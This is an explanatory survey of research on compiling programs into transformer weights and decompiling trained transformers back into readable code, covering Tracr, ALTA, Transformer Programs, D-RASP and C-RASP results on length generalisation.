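Tracr's lookup tables can need K^N entries for a function of N variables with K possible values each. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the tables with rules that include only the variables that matter. Its language also allows loops, because the compiler produces transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly.

Their program for adding two whole numbers uses these loops. It needs two more layers than the longer number has digits, and the compiled model made no errors on sampled pairs of up to 50 digits.

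Another ALTA program is closer to a grammar. It handles SCAN, a set of test tasks in which a system turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions such as JUMP JUMP. The program first parses the command into a tree with a shift-reduce parser, which puts words on a stack one at a time and combines the top items when a rule applies. It then walks through the tree and writes out the actions. Both the program and the compiled transformer get every SCAN example right. The program's variables have more than 10^60 possible combinations of values, but its rules fit into an MLP with fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons. However, the longest examples can require up to 512 layers.

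So a transformer can contain a working parser with explicit rules, at least for a toy language. SCAN's designers generated its commands from a small grammar, so a readable program was certain to exist, but nobody has that assurance about English. RASP and ALTA programs also produce one definite output at each position, whereas a language model has to assign probabilities to thousands of tokens. Weiss and colleagues expect nobody to write a strong language model in RASP, and they add that one is "not realizable in any programming language". Lindner and colleagues likewise think that full language models will probably never be compiled. Neither paper tries to prove these expectations.

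*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of AI and compilers, describes AlgorithmicLM, a 2025 project by Saldyt and Kambhampati that joins separately compiled weights so that a model can run combined algorithms. Joining components would help with any larger program, but an algorithm for a well-defined task is still much easier to specify than a language.

### Expressing a program and learning it

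*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a theorem that uses C-RASP, a simplified relative of RASP, to describe quite precisely what some transformers can express. In simplified form, a transformer with k layers and fixed numerical precision can recognise a formal language if and only if a C-RASP program of depth k defines that language. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may settle on different ones.

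Weiss and colleagues tested this by training transformers on eight tasks, with the number of layers and heads that their RASP programs called for. On seven of the eight tasks, the best network got more than 99.5 percent of outputs right. The network trained to count how often each token occurs, in inputs with a starting token, had attention that matched the RASP program's. For reversing a sequence, the match was only partial. The task seemed to need both of the program's layers, since average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 percent with one layer fewer. In the full-sized network, the second layer's attention matched the program's selector, in which each position reads from the opposite end of the input. The program's first layer computes the input's length by attending evenly to the whole sequence, but the trained head in that layer favoured the last position.

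On sorting, by contrast, a network with one layer fewer than the program needs still reached 99.0 percent accuracy. The inputs contained only 100 different symbols, and the network seems to have counted how often each one occurred, which is enough to work out the sorted sequence. The RASP program would work with an alphabet of any size. When Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to match the program's attention patterns, on sorting and two other tasks, accuracy was at least 99 percent and the patterns looked similar. The networks could learn the human solution with this extra training, but did not always learn it without.

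Shaw and colleagues found a clearer failure with parity, which means deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s. One of their programs works through the string, flipping its answer at every 1, and handles any length. Another counts all the 1s with a single attention head, then looks up whether the total is even. The researchers trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 symbols and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. All of them behaved like the counting program. They handled some longer strings but failed when a string had more 1s than any in training.

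A lookup table explains this pattern well. No training example uses the entry for 25 ones, so training doesn't determine its value. Shaw and colleagues proved a more general version for the MLP weights of compiled programs. If deleting a rule, or a condition in a rule, would not change any result on the training data, then some of the compiled weights can change freely without affecting those results. Training therefore need not produce the full program, even with supervision of every intermediate step.

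Reduced to what the training data require, the step-by-step program has 7 rules, against 31 for the counting program. But the counting program needs only one layer, and training apparently favoured low depth over fewer rules. This is a single task, but it suggests that the program a person would find simplest may not be the one a network learns.

Shaw and colleagues trained transformers with up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers on SCAN to see whether a lack of depth was the obstacle. All did poorly on test sets that required new combinations or longer outputs, and adding layers did not help. These networks learned one narrow task from scratch, so the results are weak evidence of how often a large language model finds a general algorithm. They do show that a correct existence proof can be a poor guide to what a trained network does.

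### Learning to reverse the compiler

Tracr can generate huge numbers of matching pairs of programs and weights, which can be used to train another network as a decompiler that reads a transformer's weights and writes the RASP code. Baker (2023) tried this in *Inverse Tracr* on weights that became progressively more like those of a trained model.

| Source of the weights | Models in the dataset | Code tokens correct | Whole programs correct |
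|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Tracr | about 900,000 | 73% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Tracr, then compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Trained from random weights to imitate a compiled model | 71,000 | 60% | 0% |

Accuracy fell as the weights became more realistic, but the datasets also shrank, so either could be the cause. Even the last group is an easier case than ordinarily trained networks, because its networks learned to match a compiled model's output at every layer.

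Decompilation is difficult partly because the compiler, Tracr, can merge several elementwise operations into one MLP. Baker's decompiler often missed operations merged this way. Requiring an exact copy of the source code is therefore a harsh standard, and it makes more sense to check whether the recovered program does the same thing as the original.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a decompiler on about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It reproduced 26 percent exactly, and 73 percent of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. One likely reason it produced more exact matches than Baker's decompiler is that it generated code one token at a time, with each token depending on the earlier ones, while Baker's predicted the whole program at once.

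The 73 percent is less impressive than it sounds. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60 percent behaved the same as at least one other program in the dataset on 1,000 test inputs, so a decompiler can reproduce a program's behaviour without recovering its steps. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the models it could decompile, a ratio that would rule out using it on large language models.

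The recovered code is not especially readable either. Thurnherr and Riesen write that it can take a person minutes to work out what even 5 to 12 lines do. A blog post about the project, *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, compares translating weights into RASP to translating binary into assembly, a low-level language that programmers usually avoid writing by hand. A reader given a billion lines of such code would still be far from understanding the model.

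Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built more realistic test cases in *InterpBench*, training 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr programs. Many of the programs came from *TracrBench*, a collection written by a language model. During training, the researchers replaced one component's output with its output on a different input, and the network's final answer had to change just as it would in the compiled model. Replacing a component with no role in the program had to leave the answer unchanged.

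In the example Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network. On the 16 models in the main evaluation, they showed that ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, was better than Subnetwork Probing, another such method. An earlier comparison had failed to settle which was better. The known circuits may not be perfectly accurate, because setting some components outside them to zero changed the output. The models are also tiny, and each performs only one algorithm.

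The main obstacle to using such a decompiler on a language model would remain even with better weights. Every network in its training data implements a short RASP program, so the decompiler learns to write one for whatever weights it receives. Given a network that implements no such program, it would still produce code, and the code might even run.

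## Transformers trained so that they convert into code

An ordinary network may not correspond to any short program that decompiling could find. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) guarantee that one exists by restricting a transformer before training so that every possible setting of its weights corresponds to a program much like those in RASP. They then train it on examples and convert it into Python code that computes exactly what the network computes. Unlike Tracr, this method doesn't require anyone to know the algorithm beforehand.

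### How the restriction works

In an ordinary transformer, each component can read any mixture of the residual stream's dimensions and add to all of them. Friedman and colleagues train models they call Transformer Programs, in which the stream holds a fixed set of named variables in separate dimensions, as in Tracr's compiled models. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position, and each attention head appends one more.

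Each head must pick one variable as its query, one as its key and one as the value to copy. It also has a table that pairs each query value with a single key value. At each position, the head copies from the closest position with the matching key, or from the start of the sequence if nothing matches. Some heads count the matches instead. Each MLP reads only two variables and works as a lookup table, with k² entries if both are categorical with k possible values. Finally, a classifier scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the variables and picks the highest. Its weights remain ordinary decimal numbers, stored in a table beside the code.

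Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it cannot directly train all-or-nothing choices like these. During training, each choice is therefore a set of probabilities, and a head might read 60 percent of one variable and 40 percent of another. Random noise makes the model try different options. Gradually lowering a setting called the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 during training pushes each mixture towards a single option. Afterwards, Friedman and colleagues keep the most probable option for every choice and turn each component into a Python function.

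Their simplest example has two layers with one head each. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the model must give the number that followed that letter earlier, so the answer for "a1b2b2a" is 1. The trained program made no errors on the test set. Shortened and with plainer names, it looks like this:

```
# Head 1: fetch the token one position back
def match_1(my_position, other_position):
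    if my_position == 2: return other_position == 1
    if my_position == 4: return other_position == 3
    ...
    if my_position in {1, 9}: return other_position == 0
before = copy_closest(match_1, tokens)

# Head 2: find the number that came after the same letter
def match_2(my_token, other_before):
    if my_token == "a": return other_before == "a"
    ...
answer = copy_closest(match_2, tokens)
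```

A start marker occupies position 0, so the "1" in "a1b2b2a" is at position 2. At that position, head 1 records that the previous token was "a". At the final "a", head 2 finds a position with that record and copies the "1" from it.

The program looks one position back using a list of cases rather than a general rule, and the case for position 9 is wrong. The error is harmless because position 9 is the last, so no later position uses the record. But the list has no cases for longer inputs.

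### The results in 2023

Friedman and colleagues trained programs on seven tasks from the RASP paper, using sequences of at most 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and 8 for the others. On five tasks, the best program got more than 99 percent of the output tokens right. The figure was 98.4 percent for "double histogram", which means counting how many distinct tokens occur as often as the current one, and 75.7 percent for listing the tokens by frequency. The programs were 324 to 9,975 lines long, or 160 to 892 after automatic pruning.

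The learned solutions can be very different from a programmer's. RASP can sort with two layers and one head, but the best learned sorter used three layers with eight heads each. In a smaller sorter of about 300 lines, one head checks for a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and for a 4 from later positions. Each match makes certain answers more likely at that position. Many such hints together put more than 99 percent of tokens in the right place. Each hint is easy to read, but together they look more like a collection of heuristics than a sorting algorithm.

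The method also scaled badly. With a vocabulary of 16 and inputs of up to 16 tokens, the programs did much worse than ordinary transformers, by over 50 percentage points in the worst case. Friedman and colleagues investigated this using sequence reversal, a task for which they could write a perfect two-layer program by hand. Training from random weights got only 23 to 24 percent of tokens right. When they set both attention layers by hand and trained only the MLP, accuracy rose to about 95 percent. When they instead trained only the choice of which variables the second attention layer reads, accuracy was 20 percent or less. So the restricted transformer could express the right program, but training usually failed to find it.

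The experiments also included five small language tasks. One was named-entity recognition, which here meant labelling the people, places and organisations in news reports. It was scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. The other four were classification tasks, scored by accuracy. The baselines used only individual words, without their order or context.

| Task | Word baseline | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
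|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The restriction seems to reduce performance only slightly here, but three of the five tasks hardly test it, because the word baseline does about as well as either transformer. The named-entity and question-type tasks are more informative, and on both the program clearly uses context. However, the ordinary transformers were small models trained on each task alone, so matching them was not a demanding standard even in 2023.

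The named-entity program sorts its 10,000 words into categories using four variables with 32 values each, so each word gets four labels. One label covers "Australia", "France" and "Spain", and another covers "at" and "In" but also "Saturday" and "match". A head copies the previous word's label, and if that label is the one that covers "at", the current word is more likely to be a place than an organisation. A reader can follow this rule and see that the category is rough. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading such a program as a collection of understandable features rather than as a single algorithm.

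### Shorter programs and formulas

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changes three parts of the method. Late in training, the model gradually switches to a function that can give unwanted options a weight of exactly zero. Attention heads blend the all-or-nothing matching with graded scores, and a small network sets the blend according to how uncertain the match is. Heads that count also receive information about position.

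Accuracy on listing tokens by frequency rose from 76.4 to 80.8 percent, and the program shrank from 1,334 to 894 lines. On double histogram, accuracy rose from 66.8 to 91.8 percent, but this gain is doubtful because the original method had reached 98.4 percent in the 2023 paper. For question types, the program shrank from 5,520 to 827 lines, and accuracy fell from 84.2 to 83.6 percent. These line counts include only active branches, return statements and function calls, so they are not comparable with those from 2023. The example code that Lai-Dang and colleagues print includes the matching rules but not the graded scores or the network that blends them, so it is less clear than before that the code and the network do the same thing.

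The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Weights to Code*, replaces categories with plain numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP combines two numbers into a new one. After training, the researchers test whether a head always looks a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run a search program that looks for a short formula to fit them. One task is to say whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. With the variables renamed and two identical terms merged, the extracted code amounts to this:

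```
mix    = 3.57 * (previous - 0.41) * (current - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * mix + 0.17 * current + 0.17 * previous
```

These lines can be executed, but they reveal little about what they compute. Multiplying them out and rounding gives current + previous − 2 × current × previous, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The program became readable mostly through this last step, which is ordinary algebra.

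The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks. They also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, which MIPS cannot handle. Programs for three simple tasks had 22 to about 100 lines, depending on the size of the network. A penalty on the output weights cut one program from 78 lines to 22. The inputs had only ten positions, and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules were not formulas their search could find. Their code is also a description fitted to each component, unlike the exact translation produced from a Transformer Program.

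Zhang and colleagues could also influence which program the network learned. To find the larger of two numbers, it normally learned an arithmetic formula. Without MLPs, it learned an equally correct program that uses an attention head to copy the larger number.

### Checking every possible input

All the accuracy figures so far come from samples of inputs. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, examined how much such figures can miss. They trained 240 Transformer Programs on each of nine tasks and compared the share of correct tokens with the share of completely correct answers. For the best model on each task, the results were:

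| Task | Correct tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| One type of bracket | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Two types of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Listing by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |

Even the perfect scores were misleading. In the histogram task, the program must report, at each position, how often that position's symbol occurs in the input. Lee and colleagues translated the trained program into logical constraints and used a solver, which searches for values that satisfy such constraints, to look for an input that produced a wrong answer. The solver found that for an input of seven copies of the symbol 4, the program answered six at every position instead of seven.

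The code shows why. The counting step correctly returns seven, but the classifier can only output answers from one to six, because no training example had seven as its answer. Inputs like this are rare. With six possible symbols, only six of the 279,936 sequences of length seven repeat a single symbol throughout.

Lee and colleagues tested another histogram model of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven symbols, and it failed on 42. A random test of 2,000 of these inputs would miss all 42 failures more than three times out of four. The researchers then retrained five models from scratch with many more examples of high counts, and all five answered every input correctly.

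The readable code helped only by showing that the fault was in the list of answers rather than in the counting. The solver found the failure, and trying every input works for any network, readable or not. The missing answer explains only some of the 42 errors, since 36 of them involved a symbol that occurred six times, and six was an available answer. Someone with just the list of failures might well have chosen the same remedy.

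The same approach worked less well for sorting. Adding similar examples raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 possible inputs. After about 30 exploratory runs, Lee and colleagues had one sorter that made no errors, but one of four others trained the same way made 68. For addition, better-balanced examples raised the share of correct answers from 2.73 to 76.30 percent, but the improved program still gave 31 for 19 + 22.

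Lee and colleagues traced individual errors through the code of a program that lists numbers by frequency, most frequent first. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should answer 4, 3, 1 but gave 4, 4, 1. It correctly counted four 4s, but the classifier's weights then turned that count into a large penalty for 3, the correct second answer, and a small penalty for 4. An engineer can act on an explanation like this, but it covers only one answer to one input. They did not recover the overall method of the program, which has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components.

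### What stands between these programs and language

The restriction lowers accuracy, often when mixtures of options become definite choices. About a seventh of the way through training, one of Lee and colleagues' addition models solved 90.5 percent of problems while its components could still blend several options. The Python program extracted from it at that point solved 14.2 percent. Later components apparently depended on the blends. When Lee and colleagues implemented the changes from *Adaptive Transformer Programs* themselves and tested them on listing by frequency, average token accuracy fell from 81.8 to 65.0 percent. Their set-up differed from the original, but the published gains evidently do not carry over easily.

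Recent work suggests that gradient training under these restrictions is the weak point, rather than the idea of a readable transformer. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote a transformer's weights directly in code, tested the result and revised it, without any training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, every run with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100 percent on 2,000 new examples, though sampled tests can miss errors, as one did with the faulty histogram program. The smallest accurate models had a median of 166 weights. As a test of readability, the agent described each model in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were fully accurate.

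The agent mostly used textbook algorithms, and there are none for language. Its best sentiment classifier relies on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a negation. Its models did worse at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, search directly for a C-RASP program that fits a set of examples, without using a network. They also adapt existing verification software to check such programs automatically, but checking slows down quickly as inputs get longer. For Lee and colleagues' double histogram program, the solver needed about 100 minutes for inputs of seven tokens, including the start marker, and had not finished after eight hours for inputs of eight tokens.

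The 10,000-token vocabulary of TinyStories allows 10³⁶ possible inputs as long as "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for". A lookup table that reads two token variables would need 100 million entries, which is why the 2023 language programs used rough word categories. A checker can compare a histogram program's output with a correct answer defined in one sentence, but nobody can write down the correct probability that the next word is "food".

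None of these restricted models has generated ordinary text. Lai-Dang and colleagues say that their framework lacks the mechanisms to do so, and that translating even "Hello world" into French would take substantial changes to its design and training. Developers are building larger language models to be interpretable from the start, but with other aims. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for instance, should let users trace an output to the parts of the input behind it and control the concepts in the text, neither of which requires converting the model into code.

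## Turning ordinary trained transformers back into programs

Friedman and colleagues could convert their networks into code because they had restricted them before training. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover programs from ordinary transformers trained in the standard way. They first rewrite the whole network exactly as a program, which is usually far too long to read. They then delete and simplify as much as they can while preserving the network's answers. So far they have done this only with small models that each learned a single task.

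### D-RASP

The programs are written in D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. In RASP, a selector either marks a pair of positions or does not. A D-RASP selector instead gives each pair a score of any size. `aggregate` then turns the scores into weights with the same softmax that an attention head uses, so every attention head has an exact equivalent in D-RASP.

A program starts with two variables. `token` records which token is at each position, and `pos` records the position itself. Both are vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Four operations build everything else:

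| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `select(q, k, op=A)` | scores every pair of positions, using variable q at one and k at the other |
| `aggregate(s, v)` | adds up the selectors in s, turns the totals into attention weights and averages v |
| `element_wise_op` | applies a function at each position, as an MLP does |
| `project(inp, op=A)` | turns a variable into scores for the next token |

`select` scores positions i and j as q(i)ᵀ A k(j). If q and k are both `token`, A is a table with one row and one column per vocabulary item, and the score is one entry in it. A person can look up the entry for the pair ("for", "hungry"), but can't do this with the raw query and key matrices because their dimensions have no names.

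### The exact translation

In the first layer, the residual stream at each position is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the model's learned tables of token and position vectors. A head multiplies this sum by its query matrix Q at one position and by its key matrix K at another, then takes the product of the results. Multiplying out a product of two sums gives four terms, as with (a + b)(c + d), and each term becomes a selector:

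```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=EᵀQᵀKE)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos,   op=EᵀQᵀKP)
s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token, op=PᵀQᵀKE)
s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos,   op=PᵀQᵀKP)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
```

In "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for", s1 could give "for" a high score with "hungry" wherever the two words are. s2 could give "for" a high score with the start of the text, s3 could give the ninth position a high score with "hungry", and s4 could give every position a high score with the one before it. The four scores add up to the head's original score. The variable `a1` then holds the mixture of tokens that the head reads, and `a2` holds the mixture of positions.

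The same expansion works in later layers. Each variable stands for one path through the network, such as the path from the tokens through a head in layer 1 and then a head in layer 2. The program includes MLPs unchanged, as functions of all the variables available at that point.

Layer normalisation complicates this algebra. Before each set of heads and each MLP, a GPT-2-style model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of how spread out its entries are. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor with negligible change to the model's output. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the program computes the same function as the network. The assumption is plausible for language models. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned trained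 models to satisfy it with little loss of performance.

### From 16 million lines to three

The exact program is no easier to read than the weights, because the number of paths multiplies with every layer. In a one-layer model with four heads, each head needs four selectors and two aggregates, so the heads take 24 lines and raise the number of variables from 2 to 10. Splitting the MLP into a separate function of each variable takes 10 more lines and doubles the variables to 20. Adding 20 `project` lines, a constant and the final prediction brings the program to 56 lines.

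Each additional layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and every head needs a selector for every pair of variables. In a four-layer model, 2,000 variables enter the last layer, so each of its four heads needs 4 million selectors. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same formula gives about 6 × 10³² lines.

Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer model of these sizes to find the most frequent character in a string. After pruning, both programs came down to the same three lines, shown here without the special handling of markers:

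```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

With no selectors, the first line gives every position equal weight, so `a1` holds each character's share of the input. For "obro" with a start marker and a separator, the share is 1/3 for "o" and 1/6 each for "b" and "r". The second line uses these shares as scores, so "o" scores highest.

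### How the pruning works

Huang and colleagues never write out the 16 million lines. They prune in three stages, starting with connections between whole components, each of which can carry a huge number of paths. They then prune individual paths, and finally individual selectors. Every connection has a gate that can replace the information passing through it with a learned constant. An optimiser sets the gates and constants together to minimise

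(difference from the original outputs) + λ × (number of open connections)

A larger λ gives a shorter but less accurate program. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90 percent of inputs. A program matches on an input only if it makes the same prediction as the network at every position where the task requires one.

The next step replaces learned matrices and functions with named ones from a small library. For example, `k==q` selects positions with the same value, `k==q-1` selects the previous position, and a "harden" function keeps only the largest entry of a vector. If nothing in the library works well enough, the program keeps a learned table, simplified where possible, or a learned function, which a person then has to interpret from heat maps and sample inputs.

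Much of the published code still needs this kind of interpretation, because library entries replaced only 34 percent of the `select` operations, 30 percent of the `project` operations and 19 percent of the MLP operations. The replacements usually had little effect on the match, which averaged 95 percent both before and after. But in one program, which has to find the majority in three interleaved strings, the match fell from 92 to 80 percent.

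The line counts also leave out the size of the tables. The sorting program has five lines, but one of them contains a matrix with a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers. A matrix covering a language model's vocabulary would be far larger.

### Copying with an induction head

One two-layer model, with one head per layer, learned to copy strings in which no token occurs twice. For this model, the library covered every operation. Slightly simplified, the extracted program is:

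```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has copied 14 and 23. The first-layer head labels each position with the token before it, so the 6 has the label 23. The latest token is 23, so the second-layer head selects the position labelled 23 and copies the 6 from it. After the 9, no ordinary token follows in the input, and the bias makes the end marker the most likely prediction.

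The head in the second layer is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. If a story mentions "Jane Brown" and later "Jane", an induction head makes "Brown" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues reported induction heads in real language models too, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

The Transformer Program that Friedman and colleagues trained on letters and numbers uses the same two steps, but it finds the previous position with a list of cases that ends at the training length. Here the general rule `k==q-1` replaces that list. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, the network correctly copied about 99 percent of strings of 101 to 150 tokens.

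The program also shows when this method of copying fails. If 23 occurred twice in the input, two positions would have the label 23, and the head would mix the tokens at those positions. Huang and colleagues' models did fail to copy longer strings when tokens could repeat.

On a related task, only pairs of neighbouring tokens had to be unique. Partway through training, the model's program matched the current token and the previous one with two separate selectors and added the scores. By the end of training, the model's accuracy had hardly changed, but its program was harder to read because it used a table with an entry for every possible sequence of three tokens.

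### Nested brackets by counting

Another network learned the language of correctly nested brackets with at most four open at once. At each position it has to list every symbol that may come next. The extracted program has four lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line again computes shares. After "(()", the start marker has a share of 1/4, opening brackets 2/4 and closing brackets 1/4. Each input has exactly one start marker, so its share can convert the others back into counts. The difference between opening and closing brackets is 1/4, which equals one start marker, so one bracket is open. The function in the second line then applies three rules:

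- An opening bracket may follow if the difference is less than four times the start marker's share.
- A closing bracket may follow if there are more opening than closing brackets.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

These rules are Huang and colleagues' interpretation. The library had no match for the function, so they worked out the thresholds from sample inputs and outputs.

Similar networks for depths of 2 and 12 give opening and closing brackets unequal weights and then have to correct for it. Their programs have 9 and 14 lines, respectively. The depth-2 language is the simplest of the three, yet its program is more than twice as long as the depth-4 program.

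### Programs and circuits

Interpretability researchers more often explain a behaviour with a circuit, the sub-network that produces it. They usually find the circuit using prompts built from one template, where the important words are always in the same positions, so it may not apply to other prompts. In the copying task, the relevant pair of tokens could be anywhere in the input, so a circuit would have to connect the answer to every position. The program handles every position with a single `aggregate`.

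A circuit also doesn't show what each component computes, and two circuits that look different may do the same thing. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent character, each from a different random starting point. Pruning left seven different graphs of components, but converting the ten networks into programs produced the same program every time.

### The length-generalisation conjecture

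Earlier research on length generalisation, which means success on inputs longer than any in training, led Huang and colleagues to expect their method to work on some networks and fail on others. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found that transformers can generalise this way on some tasks. For example, a model that learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers could also do so almost perfectly in sequences of 100.

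Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length. The solution must be a simple program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. The training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs. The conjecture might hold because transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. But they presented it as a way to predict behaviour, and did not claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program.

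*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) made the conjecture more precise with C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition and compare weighted sums of such counts. For example, "more a's than b's so far" is written #[a] > #[b]. The paper guarantees length generalisation for any task that has a C-RASP program, under an idealised model of learning. This model assumes that a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs will settle on one algorithm, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, but real training does not guarantee this.

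Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP and C-RASP define the same functions if D-RASP programs round their values to a fixed precision, do not use `pos`, and satisfy a technical constraint on their matrices.

The length of the program matters as well as its existence. Parity has no C-RASP program, and transformers fail to generalise on it. If strings may contain at most 50 a's, a program does exist, because it can list every even number up to 50. Transformers still fail on this version, which looks like a counterexample to the conjecture. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure by the length of the list, which grows in proportion to the limit on a's. The paper proves that, for two restricted forms of C-RASP, the number of examples sufficient for generalisation is at most exponential in the length of the program.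 A program for "more than k a's" only needs to contain the number k, which takes about log k symbols, and transformers generalise almost perfectly on that task. Because the result is only an upper bound, it makes the failure on bounded parity unsurprising but doesn't prove that it had to happen.

### Which networks decompiled

If networks generalise because they contain short programs, decompilation should succeed on the networks that generalise. Huang and colleagues tested this on models with one to four layers, trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best and required it to reach at least 90 percent accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

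| Tasks | Generalised | Generalised and decompiled | Did not generalise | Did not generalise but decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The pattern also appeared among models trained on the same task. When the task was copying strings in reverse, a two-layer and a four-layer model, each with one head per layer, both generalised and decompiled. A two-layer model with four heads per layer got none of the longest strings right and did not decompile.

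Some of these results are weaker evidence than they look. Three of the nine decompiled formal languages need no attention. The program for one of them, the language of strings made up only of 1s, is a constant, and the programs for the other two are tables of which symbols can follow which. The addition model, one of the failures, solved only half of its problems even at training lengths, so there may have been no algorithm to recover.

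The pattern was also less exact when Huang and colleagues trained ten models from different random starting points on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 were successfully decompiled, but the two groups differed. On copying with unique pairs, all ten generalised and seven were successfully decompiled. On the interleaved majority task, none generalised but two were successfully decompiled.

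### What a failure to decompile means

Huang and colleagues attribute most failures to the network rather than the method. They argue that a model that does not generalise probably relies on heuristics, so it has no short program to extract. They accept that the method can also miss a program, for example when the model depends on layer normalisation in a way that a constant cannot reproduce.

The test itself explains part of this pattern. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those on which a non-generalising network makes mistakes, and a short program is unlikely to reproduce erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and much worse beyond. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six decompiled. The other three still failed, and because they made almost no mistakes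 at those lengths, their failure is better evidence of a tangled solution.

The five languages on which a model generalised but did not decompile show that the decompilation method has gaps. One is nested brackets with a depth of at most three. A short program for it clearly exists, since changing the four in the depth-4 rules to a three produces one. The network made no errors at any tested length, yet no program with constant divisors matched it. The network may follow a simple procedure that D-RASP cannot express because it uses the changing divisor.

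Another of the five languages contains the strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. C-RASP cannot express this language, so here theory predicts the failure to decompile. Yet the network scored 100 percent at every length. Huang and colleagues suspect that their random test strings included too few hard cases.

They also tried pruning the failed models with layer normalisation left intact. Most still needed a large share of their connections to match the original. This suggests that layer normalisation is not the only obstacle and supports the view that these networks contain no short program. The evidence is not conclusive, because a simple algorithm spread over many heads would also need many connections.

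For any regular language, meaning one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, researchers can now at least determine whether a C-RASP program exists. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this. The answer is hard to guess. Strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" look much like strings built from "ab" and "aabb", but transformers generalise very differently on the two. In the paper's experiments, the existence of a C-RASP program predicted generalisation better than earlier classifications did.

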